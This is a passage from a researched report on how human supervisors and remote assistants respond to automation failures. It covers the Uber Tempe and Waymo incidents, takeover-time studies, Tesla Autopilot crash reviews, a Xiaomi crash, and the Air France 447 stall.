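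Those figures seem to subtract the 2.1 seconds the car needed to stop. The distance method used above for the Ford crashes gives slightly more time. With the 0.92 g of braking that police measured on that road, and 0.2 seconds for the brakes to build up, the last moment to brake was about 1.3 seconds before impact. The time available was therefore 2.6 seconds from the end of the bend, or 4.3 seconds from the first detection.

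An attentive operator would probably have managed that, and the NTSB concluded the same. But Uber expected operators to intervene only when a collision was imminent, not whenever the software misidentified something. An operator who saw Herzberg would have had to guess whether the car had detected her too, and waiting to see if it braked would have used up most of the available time. The software detected the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, just too late to avoid the collision by braking. By the time the operator looked up, it was too late for her to stop.

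### Training, phones and the missing second person

The operator's failure to respond is hard to attribute to poor training. Uber's course lasted three weeks and included a closed track where motorised dummies simulated pedestrians crossing illegally. She had driven this route in autonomous mode 73 times, had no disciplinary record and had received a performance award. She and other operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing the road away from pedestrian crossings.

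She could also respond to an alert. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system signalled that it was disengaging, and she took manual control three seconds later. Nothing prompted her to look for failures that the system did not signal, and she was looking down for 34% of the time that the car was moving on public roads. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds and passed without incident on the same stretch of road where the crash later happened.

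The NTSB called the operator's distraction a typical effect of complacency, which here amounts to overreliance on the automation. Records from a streaming service show that a television programme played on her account throughout the trip, although company rules banned phone use. She broke the rule deliberately, and one person's behaviour cannot show how much the automation encouraged it. Uber's records suggest that she was not unusual. Between April 2017 and February 2018, its supervisors caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule, although they checked cabin video infrequently and usually only after a report. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine.

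Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to log events on a laptop. It then gave both tasks to the driver, who logged events on a simplified tablet. Uber said this allowed it to run more cars. The NTSB accepted that the tablet made logging easier, but found that the change gave the driver more to do and removed a colleague who might have spotted a hazard or reminded her to watch the road.

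Supervisors could have partly made up for this by using the cabin cameras, but the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's video before the crash. Uber's test division had no safety department, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. It also applied its drug-testing policy so loosely that it did not test her even after the crash.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's weak risk assessment, weak oversight and weak measures against complacency as contributing factors. It also listed Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again and capped speeds at 25 mph. If the driver looked away for several seconds, a new camera sounded a chime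 and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber also removed the one-second delay and kept the Volvo's emergency braking on.

### The criminal case

Prosecutors charged the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide but declined to charge Uber. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Her lawyers said that she had been reading a work messaging app on a company phone on her knee, while the programme played on her own phone on the passenger seat. The NTSB had concluded that she was looking at her personal phone, although the phone was out of the cabin camera's view. Because she pleaded guilty, no trial settled which account was correct. In both accounts she was looking away from the road, but if her lawyers were right, part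 of the distraction came from Uber's messaging.

### What a Waymo remote assistant does

Waymo classes its robotaxis as Level 4. When the software is unsure about something, the car can send a question to a remote assistant, who replies with information or advice. Waymo says in *Advice, not control* (2026) that its assistants must hold driving licences and pass background checks, drug tests and tests of colour vision and spatial recognition. Assistants "do not directly control, steer, or drive the vehicle", according to a company statement in Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*. Only a US-based Event Response Team, which handles crashes and other incidents, can move a stopped car remotely.

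Waymo's remote assistants do not passively watch live video from the cars, a Waymo executive told Senator Edward Markey in a letter described in *Waymo denies using remote drivers after Senate testimony goes viral*. So nobody is watching for mistakes that the software has not flagged. When a Waymo hit a student in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, the car braked on its own. According to the NTSB, the remote assistant called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb.

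Waymo has about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43. Half work in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). The ratio is a poor guide to workload without the number of questions each car sends. Senator Markey's office (2026) asked seven companies, including Waymo, how often remote staff step in, and all seven refused to say.

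### A wrong answer in Austin

On the morning of January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children on the other side of the road. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, and Texas law requires drivers in both directions to wait. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes these events in a preliminary account and gives no probable cause.

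The remote assistant's wrong answer clearly contributed to the car passing the bus. Time pressure is a poor explanation for that answer, since the car had already stopped and could have stayed there. The NTSB's account does not describe what the assistant could see, how long the answer took or how many other requests were waiting, so it does not establish whether the fault lay mainly with the assistant, the view the assistant was given or the procedure. Five human drivers also passed the same bus, so the mistake is not unique to remote work.

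The software also contributed, because it acted on an answer that contradicted the scene in front of the car. All seven companies had told Senator Markey's office that their systems would ignore dangerous advice, and the office thinks the Austin case casts doubt on that claim.

One wrong answer cannot explain all the incidents. The school district has reported several Waymo cars passing stopped buses since the school year began in 2025, and the NTSB describes an assistant's reply in only one of these cases. NHTSA opened an inquiry in October 2025, and Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles for a software update in December, a month before the assistant's mistake. The NTSB later added a March 25 incident to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* (2026).

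### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a remote assistant a request to confirm that they may proceed, and wait for the reply. In a filing to the state's utilities commission, Waymo (2026) says that the cars operated without notable problems in the first hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above normal and replies slowed, leaving some cars stopped at intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

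Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes a "backlog" of requests. The post also says that Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that the company introduced the confirmation checks in its early days and was adapting them to a larger fleet.

A backlog can form quickly. If *c* assistants each take *h* seconds per request, they can answer at most 60*c*/*h* requests a minute. With 70 assistants and an invented figure of 30 seconds per request, the limit is 140 a minute. If 160 requests arrive each minute, the queue grows by 20 a minute, and after ten minutes a car joining it waits almost a minute and a half. On an ordinary day, requests from different cars are mostly unrelated, but a power cut causes hundreds of cars to request help for the same reason at once, much as a plant upset can set off an alarm flood.

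Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. A summary by San Francisco's county transportation authority (SFCTA) misreports these stops as more than 1,500 stalled cars. Waymo adds that not all the stops were at dark signals, and that over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. The filing does not include how long the stops lasted.

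A stopped car can still do harm. According to the *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a stationary Waymo held up an ambulance for 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. Waymo told city officials that the surge in requests had delayed answers on both the hotline and the assistants' separate queue. The surge does not explain every problem, because firefighters had to move a Waymo at the burning substation at about 2:20 p.m., well before the time Waymo gives for the rise in requests.

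Waymo has since added an internal alarm for sudden jumps in requests about dark traffic signals, and a way to mark a blackout area so that cars there send fewer requests. At a city hearing in March 2026, its representatives could not say how many extra staff it had hired to handle surges, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

### Watching one car and answering many

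| | Uber's operator in Tempe | Waymo's remote assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Cars per person | One | About 43 for each assistant on duty |
| What prompts a response | The operator has to notice the hazard | A question from the car |
| If nobody responds | The car drives on | At a dark signal, the car waits |
| Documented failure | Missed a pedestrian | A wrong answer in Austin, late answers in San Francisco |

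Uber's operator had the kind of monitoring job that Bainbridge thought people do badly. Training taught her how to respond to a pedestrian but could not keep her watching the road, and Uber rarely checked whether she was. Waymo's remote assistants don't have to monitor a car continuously. Each question they receive from a car is about a specific problem, and if the car waits for the answer, they have time to think.

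Remote assistance works only if the software detects its own uncertainty early enough to request help. In Tempe, the software repeatedly reclassified Herzberg without alerting anyone. A request sent when it finally detected the emergency would have been too late to help. Waymo gives the typical one-way delay as 150 milliseconds to its US centres and 250 to those abroad, so the signal's round trip alone would have taken 0.3 to 0.5 of the remaining 1.2 seconds. When so little time is left, a driverless car depends entirely on its own software and brakes.

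Sharing assistants among many cars also means that a shortage of assistants can delay every car waiting for a reply, whereas Vasquez's lapse affected one car. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others, so clearing a street could depend on which car moved first. Staff who treat each request as a separate problem may not notice that the order matters.

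## How quickly drivers respond: experiments and road data

Waymo's remote assistants answer questions that a car sends, while the drivers of the two Fords had to spot the hazard themselves. Researchers have timed drivers with and without a prompt. In most experiments, timing starts with a takeover request, so the results leave out the time a driver needs to recognise a silent failure and realise that the car will not deal with it.

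### Takeover requests

Drivers who are in no hurry can take a long time to resume control. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, had 26 people use an automated car in a simulator, once while monitoring it and once while reading a newspaper. The requests to take control came in ordinary motorway traffic at 70 mph, with no emergency ahead. Drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to respond, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety*. Their response times were longer and more variable when they were reading.

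The requests came every 30 to 45 seconds, so the drivers had plenty of practice. The longest times may therefore reflect drivers' willingness to take over as much as their ability, since a driver with no deadline can finish reading a paragraph first.

Most other experiments have put drivers under more pressure. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined the results of 129 studies. The mean takeover times in those studies ran from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72, as Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) report in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles. Zhang and colleagues found that mean times were shorter when:

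- the situation was more urgent;
- the driver was not holding a device;
- the driver was not doing a task that required looking at something else;
- the driver had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment;
- the request included a sound or a vibration.

Age had no consistent effect. Earlier takeovers affect how drivers respond, so all these figures may not apply to an owner who receives a first request after months of uneventful driving.

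Martens and Zhang (2020), who co-wrote the meta-analysis, point out in their slides *Transition from automated to manual driving* that it used mean times. Individual drivers could therefore have taken much longer than the 2.72-second average. Response times also varied more in conditions with longer means. Liang and colleagues add that the distribution typically has a long tail of slow responses. A car that allowed only the average time would not give many drivers enough time to respond.

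Their review also lists results from individual experiments, including these:

| What differed | Shorter mean time | Longer mean time |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Light: 2.6 s | Heavy: 3.5 s |
| Driver's age, while reading | Younger: 3.6 s | Older: 4.3 s |
| Type of request, while watching a video | Visual and vibration: 1.9 s | Visual only: 2.4 s |
| Time budget | 5 s: 2.1 s | 7 s: 2.9 s |

Another experiment on their list found no difference between age groups. Results from real cars also differ from those in simulators. In 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers, the mean response time was only 1.14 seconds. Liang and colleagues therefore warn against applying simulator results directly to the road, though the two groups of drivers may also have differed in training and in what they were doing.

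### Why a fast response can be a poor one

The last row of the table shows why response speed is a misleading measure of safety. Drivers who had less time responded sooner, but Liang and colleagues conclude from several studies that tight time budgets lead to worse takeovers, in which drivers overreact and, in the worst case, crash.

Part of the explanation is that drivers can have their hands and feet back on the controls before they understand the traffic well enough to know which way to steer. The movement takes about the same time in different situations, probably because it is close to a reflex. Understanding the traffic takes longer, and how long depends on what is happening.

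According to the University of Southampton, Eriksson also warned that in routine handovers, a lead time as short as seven seconds could make drivers swerve, change lanes suddenly or brake harshly. Those reactions are acceptable when a driver has to avoid a crash, but in ordinary motorway driving they endanger other people.

More time helps, up to a point. Liang and colleagues propose that outcomes first improve as the time budget grows and then slowly get worse, partly because drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm. This is still a hypothesis, and nobody has fitted a curve to it. They suggest that cars should predict how long a particular driver will need and add a buffer:

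time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer

Subtracting takeover times from the time budgets recommended in ten studies gives an estimated average buffer of 6.0 seconds, on top of a takeover time of 2.65 seconds. This estimate may be too low. In eight of the ten studies, the recommended budget was at least as long as the longest one tested, so the researchers could not have seen whether drivers would do better with more time.

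Drivers can respond well to a takeover request that comes before the hazard is visible. *The automation effect* (Pipkorn, 2020) describes a test-track experiment in which drivers did not have to supervise the car and received a takeover request shortly before a hazard came into view. All of them took control, none crashed, and they handled the hazard about as well as they did after driving manually. Earlier simulator studies had found worse driving after automation. Pipkorn thinks the timing of the request most likely explains the difference, because these drivers resumed control before they had to deal with the hazard. The automated periods were shorter than 15 minutes, so the result may not hold after several hours of automation.

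### Crashing with eyes on the hazard

Drivers did much worse without a takeover request. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018), 21 of 76 drivers on a test track hit an object they were looking at. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues later reviewed the videos to find when each driver had reacted, in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (2021).

The participants spent 30 minutes supervising a Volvo that followed another car at up to 70 km/h. The car appeared to drive itself, but a person in the back seat was controlling it. The researchers had told participants that they were responsible for watching the road and that the system could not handle some situations, such as objects in the lane. Most had received classroom training on this. During the drive, anyone who looked away for too long or too often received a reminder.

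The hazard, a rubbish bag or an inflatable car in the lane, first became visible as the Volvo came over a crest, about 11 seconds before the Volvo reached it. About three seconds later, the car in front blocked the view. That car then swerved out of the lane, and the object reappeared about 60 metres ahead, with three seconds left. The Volvo neither braked nor gave a warning. The researchers had described this limitation beforehand, so the failure was a design limit, not a malfunction.

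All but one of the 76 drivers kept their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds. Of those who crashed, a third never put a hand on the wheel, about half never started to steer, and none braked. Drivers' trust in the automation made a large difference, while requiring them to keep their hands on the wheel made little.

| Group | Drivers | Crashed |
|---|---|---|
| Hands required on the wheel | 30 | 9 (30%) |
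| Hands not required on the wheel | 46 | 12 (26%) |
| High trust | 46 | 21 (46%) |
| Medium trust | 4 | 0 |
| Low trust | 26 | 0 |

Drivers with high and low trust first showed surprise at about the same time, some 7.5 seconds before reaching the object, but the median low-trust driver began to steer 1.9 seconds before reaching it and the median high-trust driver only 1.1 seconds before. Almost all of those who crashed said afterwards that they had expected the car to act. They had noticed the object but had not understood that they needed to act themselves, so their response failed at diagnosis.

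Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that people continually predict what they are about to see and act when the prediction fails. A driver who expects the car to brake would therefore tolerate more looming (the apparent growth of an object as the car nears it) before stepping in. This would explain the late steering, but the experiment did not test it against other explanations.

The findings on trust also call for caution, because the researchers asked drivers about it after the event, when they already knew whether they had crashed, and this may have affected their answers. People on a test track, with a researcher in the car and a soft object ahead, may also wait longer than they would on a public road. But the comparison of the two hands-on-wheel groups does not depend on drivers' memories. It casts doubt on steering-wheel sensors as a safeguard against this type of crash, although holding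 the wheel might still help if a car suddenly steered the wrong way.

The result also shows a limit of camera-based monitoring, because no measure of gaze direction would have identified the drivers who watched the object and waited. Better software could, however, catch the pattern of short glances away from the road that the Ford's camera missed in San Antonio.

Waiting is often right when automation works. In *Do you trust me?*, a study of cars that swerved around a hazard automatically, most participants did not intervene after a couple of hours of driving on public roads. Their inaction did no harm because the car handled the hazard. Not intervening would have caused a crash in the Volvo experiment, and drivers have little information to help them tell the two situations apart.

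Drivers still miss some automation failures when failures are frequent. De Winter, Stanton and colleagues (2016), in *The effects of driving with different levels of unreliable automation*, ran two simulator experiments in which drivers had to intervene about once every three minutes. Drivers responded quickly when a pedestrian stepped into the road or a car ahead braked, but often did not respond when the automation failed while their car was moving slowly. In one of these failures, the car slowed for a red light as usual, then the automation switched off just before the junction and left the car to roll through the light. The scene looked normal until drivers had little time left to intervene.

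### Showing drivers what the car has detected

A display that continuously shows what the car has detected could help even when the car does not recognise its own failure, because the driver can notice that something is missing. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, tested this idea on 48 drivers in a simulator. One group saw boxes projected onto the view of the road, around the objects the car had detected. Another saw the car's planned path, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. Each driver encountered six silent failures in a town, such as the car failing to detect a pedestrian.

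Drivers failed to take over in 32 of the 218 events analysed, or about 15%. That rate is high given that they had practised a silent failure beforehand and were experiencing one after another. Those who did take over usually did so late, with an average of 1.1 seconds to spare, although the hazard or a clue to it had been visible for at least eight seconds. Drivers did worse at night and when the hazard was initially hidden.

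The displays had no clear direct effect on whether drivers took over. Wang and colleagues found an indirect effect, because the displays improved drivers' awareness of the situation and drivers with better awareness were more likely to take over. But the drivers rated their own awareness after each event, and someone who has just missed a pedestrian may give a low rating for that reason. The paper is also inconsistent about darkness. Its results section reports lower awareness at night, while its discussion reports higher awareness and uses this to support a "night-time vigilance effect".

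Boxes around detected objects improved awareness the most. Trust also depended on the display, and clearly increased when drivers saw the planned path, alone or with the boxes. Given the Volvo experiment, greater trust could be a drawback if the driver's main job is to catch the car's mistakes. Drivers who saw both the path and the boxes reported lower awareness than those who saw only the boxes, possibly because the view was too crowded. The simulator paused as soon as someone took over, so this experiment cannot show whether the displays helped drivers steer or brake well afterwards.

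### Takeovers on real roads

Road data avoid the artificial setting of experiments but are harder to interpret. The largest road dataset reviewed here is ADAS-TO, from Wang and Zhou's (2026) *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*. It contains 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers in 99 car models. Each recording runs from ten seconds before the automation disengaged to ten seconds after. The recordings come from openpilot, driver-assistance software that either controlled the car or logged data while the manufacturer's own system did. About two-thirds of the recordings involve manufacturers' systems.

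Drivers usually took over to turn, change lanes or stop at a light, which many Level 2 systems cannot do, rather than to respond to a failure. Wang and Zhou excluded these takeovers and some unclear cases, leaving 6,206 in which the driver stayed in lane or followed another vehicle.

They then measured the time to collision, which is the time until the car would hit the vehicle ahead if neither changed speed. With a gap *s* and a closing speed *c*:

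time to collision = *s* / *c*

In 2,031 cases, the car was still gaining on the vehicle ahead when the automation disengaged. In 78.5% of these cases, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. In takeovers that involved braking, the average time to collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after disengagement. The danger often peaks after the driver has taken over, so a system that judges success at the moment of takeover will miss that peak.

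This doesn't mean that 78.5% of the drivers responded badly. If *b* is the rate at which braking reduces the closing speed, the time to collision changes at the rate:

−1 + *sb* / *c*²

The time to collision therefore keeps falling until *b* exceeds *c*²/*s*, which is twice the steady braking needed to avoid a collision. If a car is 40 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second, the time to collision is 4 seconds. Braking that cuts the closing speed by 1.5 metres per second every second will prevent a crash with about 7 metres to spare, but the time to collision will still fall at first. Some of the 78.5% must be adequate responses of this sort, and Wang and Zhou say that a falling time to collision does not make a crash unavoidable.

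Wang and Zhou separately reviewed 749 takeovers with signs of danger, such as very hard braking. In 323 of them, the car was rapidly approaching a vehicle ahead, and in 40% of those the time to collision fell below two seconds after the takeover. In 97 of the 323, a vehicle visible on the video was missing from the recorded sensor data, appeared there late or did not match it. Some of these may have been silent failures, but it is impossible to tell from the recordings whether a sensor, the software or the logging was at fault.

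Some data also support the idea that drivers act when a car departs from what they expect. Wang and Zhou modelled how people brake after taking over and compared this with what the automation had been doing beforehand. Drivers were more likely to take over when the car was closing in faster than the model predicted, but adding this measure improved the prediction of takeovers only slightly.

ADAS-TO records only takeovers. A driver who should have intervened but didn't would normally not appear in it, so the data cannot show how often drivers fail to respond. The data also cannot show what would have happened if the automation had stayed on. And people who install openpilot or contribute their recordings to a research project may know more about driver assistance than most owners.

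### The US review of Tesla Autopilot crashes

Crash records have the opposite bias because they leave out drivers who intervened in time. The largest official review of such records is NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, EA22-002, which ran from June 2022 to April 2024 (NHTSA, 2024). It grew out of an inquiry begun in 2021. When NHTSA upgraded that inquiry, it said it would examine whether Autopilot was undermining "the effectiveness of the driver’s supervision".

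The early work examined Teslas that had hit emergency vehicles at incident scenes. Where video existed, the emergency vehicles should have been visible to the driver for an average of eight seconds before impact, according to Fortune (2022). Autopilot gave up control less than a second before impact on average, far too late to serve as a takeover request. The Drive's *Tesla Nearing Recall for Autopilot as Feds Escalate Investigation* reports that in 11 of the crashes, the drivers had their hands on the wheel but took no evasive action in the last two to five seconds. This looks much like the Volvo experiment, but the crash data do not show where the drivers were looking.

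The final review covered more types of crash. NHTSA had enough data on 109 crashes to estimate how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard.

| How long the hazard was visible before impact | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 5 seconds | 50 | 46% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| More than 10 seconds | 19 | 17% |

A lack of time does not easily explain the 19 crashes in the last row. Most of the 40 in the middle row were probably avoidable too, although drivers need part of the available time for braking. The 50 in the first row may not all have been response failures, because some drivers may have had four seconds and others less than one.

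NHTSA's analysis included 211 crashes in which 14 people died and 49 were injured. It concluded that Autopilot's design had not been good enough to keep drivers engaged, a conclusion that did not depend on finding a malfunction. In its closing summary, NHTSA described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do. Tesla recalled all its vehicles with Autopilot because the controls against misuse were insufficient.

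Neither the road recordings nor the crash review can be used to estimate how likely a driver is to respond to a silent failure, because that would require a count of all such failures, including those that drivers corrected easily and those that ended harmlessly without anyone noticing. The Volvo experiment comes closest because every participant faced the same failure, but its 28% crash rate applies only to one staged hazard.

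### A driver who responded to the warning

On the night of March 29, 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier at motorway roadworks in Anhui province, China, killing all three people in it. The car had been running Navigate on Autopilot, Xiaomi's Level 2 system. The roadworks had closed its lane and diverted traffic onto the opposite carriageway. Xiaomi published this sequence from the car's data three days later:

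| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:27:17 | The system is on, at 116 km/h |
| 22:28:17 | The car gives a mild distraction alert |
| 22:36:48 | The car tells the driver to hold the wheel |
| 22:44:24 | The car warns of an obstacle ahead and begins to slow down |
| 22:44:25 | The driver takes control, steering left and braking |
| 22:44:26 | The driver brakes slightly harder |
| 22:44:26 to 22:44:28 | The car hits the barrier; its last confirmed speed is about 97 km/h |

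The driver took control about a second after the warning, much faster than the 2.72-second average in the meta-analysis. But the warning came only two to four seconds before impact. By the method used for the Ford crashes, a car at 116 km/h needs about 59 metres to stop. This car covered roughly 60 to 115 metres after the warning, so the driver had between zero and just under two seconds to begin full braking. According to Xiaomi's data, the driver pressed the brake pedal less than halfway. Harder braking would have reduced the impact speed but might not have prevented the crash.

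*Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* points out that a sudden failure may not leave a supervising driver enough time to regain awareness of the surroundings. Here the driver had to understand the road layout, choose between steering and braking, and act on that choice within a few seconds.

The roadworks themselves were also a cue. The time available to respond began when an attentive driver could first have seen them, but Xiaomi's timeline does not include that moment, so nobody can tell from the published data whether the driver missed an earlier chance to respond or never had enough time.

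## Air France 447: an announced disconnection that the crew misread

The Xiaomi driver had at most a few seconds between the car's warning and the barrier. The pilots of Air France flight 447 also got a clear alert when their automation disconnected, but they were 35,000 feet above the Atlantic with no obstacle ahead. Their Airbus A330, flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on June 1, 2009, hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the alert, killing all 228 people on board. The BEA, France's air accident investigator, reconstructed the flight from recorders that search teams recovered from the seabed two years later. This account follows the BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

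### From the disconnection to the sea

The captain had left to rest eight minutes before the trouble began. The co-pilot in the right-hand seat, aged 32 and with about 2,900 flying hours, was the pilot flying. The co-pilot on the left, with about 6,500 hours, was monitoring.

An airliner measures its speed with pitot probes, forward-facing tubes that register the pressure of the oncoming air. Ice crystals probably collected in the A330's three probes faster than the heaters could clear them, so the measured speeds dropped and no longer agreed. The autopilot and the autothrust, which controls engine power, then disconnected.

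The flight computers also switched from normal to alternate control law. A control law is the set of rules by which the computers translate the pilot's stick movements into movements of the control surfaces. Under normal law, the aircraft cannot stall even if the pilot holds the stick fully back. Alternate law, which applied for the rest of the flight, removes that protection and leaves only a stall warning.

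| Seconds after disconnection | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | An alert sounds as the autopilot disconnects; the aircraft rolls right; the pilot flying takes control and pulls the nose up |
| 3 to 5 | The autothrust disconnects, leaving engine power fixed |
| 5 to 8 | The stall warning sounds twice, for less than a second each time |
| 11 | The monitoring pilot says they have lost the speeds |
| 13 to 20 | He reads out system messages in a disorganised order |
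| After 20 | He says that the aircraft is climbing and asks several times for a descent; the pilot flying lowers the nose, but not enough to stop the climb |
| 31 | The left-hand speed display is correct again |
| 46 | The stall warning starts to sound continuously; the pilot flying selects maximum thrust and pulls the nose up |
| About 61 | All three speeds are correct again, at 185 knots; the aircraft is near its peak of about 38,000 feet |
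| 97 | The captain returns |
| About 100 | The stall warning stops; the aircraft is at about 35,000 feet and falling at 10,000 feet a minute |
| About 132 | The pilot flying lowers the nose, and the stall warning soon returns |
| 252 | Ground-proximity warnings begin |
| 263 | The aircraft hits the sea with its nose 16 degrees up |

The original failure came from a limit in the probes' design. The probes met requirements stricter than the certification standards, but those standards did not represent the ice crystals found at high altitude. The autopilot disconnected as designed. No speed display was wrong for more than about a minute during the icing, so the failure ended by itself while the crew was still responding.

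### Why lowering the nose ends a stall

A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle, known as the angle of attack. Its lift is:

lift = ½ × air density × speed² × wing area × lift coefficient

The lift coefficient rises with the angle of attack, so a slowing aircraft can hold its height for a while by raising its nose. Beyond a critical angle, the wing stalls: air no longer flows smoothly over the top of it, so lift falls and drag rises sharply. Pulling the nose up makes the stall worse. To recover, the pilot lowers the nose, which reduces the angle and restores the smooth flow, and the aircraft regains speed as it descends.

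At cruising height, the margin is small. The BEA puts the difference between the normal angle of attack and the one that triggers the warning at about 1.5 degrees. Climbing also uses up speed. If thrust only balances drag, the speed after a climb of height *h* is:

final speed² = initial speed² − 2*gh*

An A330 cruising at about 460 knots through the air loses roughly 80 knots in a climb of 3,000 feet. Flight 447 lost more because its engines were producing less power than level flight required when the autothrust disconnected. Once it had stalled, even maximum thrust could not overcome the drag.

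The aircraft's attitude was misleading because the nose pointed above the horizon while the aircraft fell. At the last recorded moment, it was descending about as fast as it was moving forward, so the air was coming from roughly 45 degrees below the horizon and the angle of attack was around 60 degrees. The pilots had no instrument that displayed the angle of attack.

### Two missed diagnoses

The crew noticed the disconnection at once, and the pilot flying took control within seconds. Within about 11 seconds, he and his colleague recognised that something was wrong with the speeds. But neither called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure, in which pilots switch off the remaining automatic guidance and set a known combination of pitch and thrust.

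The cockpit displays made this first diagnosis harder. The computers had detected that the measured speeds were inconsistent, but no message reported this. The messages listed the consequences, such as the loss of autothrust and the change of control law. One gave a maximum speed but no minimum, which may have led the pilots to think the danger was flying too fast.

The crew also failed to recognize the stall, and this second missed diagnosis was the fatal one. Neither co-pilot mentioned the stall warning during the 54 seconds it sounded continuously, or the shaking that accompanied the stall. The pilot flying said he had the impression that they had speed. He cut the thrust to idle and tried to extend the speedbrakes, which suggests he thought the aircraft was going too fast. He may also have believed that it could not stall, which would have been true under normal law.

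The flight director, a pair of bars on each pilot's display that indicates how to steer, probably added to the confusion. The bars disappeared when the airspeed readings disagreed but came back without any action by the crew. For most of the continuous stall warning, they were set to guide the pilots to climb at 1,400 feet a minute. The recordings do not show whether the pilot flying was following them, although the BEA thinks he probably tried to.

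### A warning that stopped when the stall deepened

The stall warning depends on sensors that measure the angle of attack. Designers considered the airflow below 60 knots too weak for a reliable measurement, so the computers discarded readings below that speed to prevent false alarms. That made sense for an aircraft moving slowly on the ground, but it also silenced the warning in an extreme stall, when air strikes the forward-facing speed probes at a steep angle. The probes then register too little pressure, and the measured speed can fall below 60 knots.

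When the captain came back, the angle of attack was above 40 degrees and the measured speeds had fallen so low that the stall warning stopped. Whenever the pilot flying lowered the nose far enough, the measurements became valid again and the warning returned, and raising the nose could stop it. A pilot judging by sound alone would have concluded that lowering the nose, which was the correct action, was causing the problem. On at least two occasions, the pilot flying responded to the warning's return by raising the nose, though he never said why.

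This logic cannot explain how the aircraft got into the stall, because the warning had already sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The logic mattered more for the captain, who had not seen the start of the emergency and heard a warning that kept stopping and starting. Icing had also cut short the first two warnings. The angle of attack that triggers the warning depends on the measured speed, and when the speed readings fell sharply, the threshold rose to about 10 degrees, well above the aircraft's actual angle. These brief warnings may have led the crew to treat the later one as false. Another alert, for leaving the assigned altitude, sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning and may have made the stall warning harder to hear.

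### Startle and missing practice

Startle, an abrupt reaction to something sudden and unexpected, can disrupt both movement and thought. The BEA considers surprise at the disconnection a normal reaction for any crew and thinks startle explains the pilot's first, excessive pull on the stick. Alternate law also made the aircraft respond differently in roll, and he moved the stick almost from one side to the other while trying to level the wings.

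Startle does not as easily explain why he kept the nose up. The BEA suggests several possible reasons, including that he was absorbed in controlling the roll or was acting on an earlier wish to climb above the clouds, but it could not choose between them. A similar case from 2003 suggests that the effect of startle need not last. After ice blocked at least two probes on an A330 flown by the Brazilian airline TAM, both pilots pulled back and raised the nose by 8 degrees. When the stall warning sounded, they pushed forward firmly, and the aircraft stayed within 600 feet of its altitude.

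The pilots of flight 447 had little relevant practice. Both co-pilots had done a simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed in the previous six months, but at low altitude and without the many messages they saw that night. Their stall exercises had taken place at about 10,000 feet, with instructors telling them what to expect. Neither co-pilot had trained in flying by hand at high altitude.

The evidence suggests that the pilots had never properly learned to fly by hand in cruise, because the autopilot normally does this and their training did not make up for the lack of practice. There is less evidence that their manual skill had faded, as Bainbridge described, though it may have. An internal Air France safety review had found that some long-haul pilots handled aircraft poorly, but nobody had measured how these two pilots' skills changed over time.

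The pilots also coordinated poorly. The monitoring pilot saw the climb and asked for the right correction, then went back to looking for the cause. He could not easily see how his colleague was moving the stick, because on an Airbus it is a small lever at each pilot's outer side. He also switched the right-hand display to another source of speed data just as its original source was recovering, which prolonged the false reading. When he briefly took control, the other pilot took it back without saying so.

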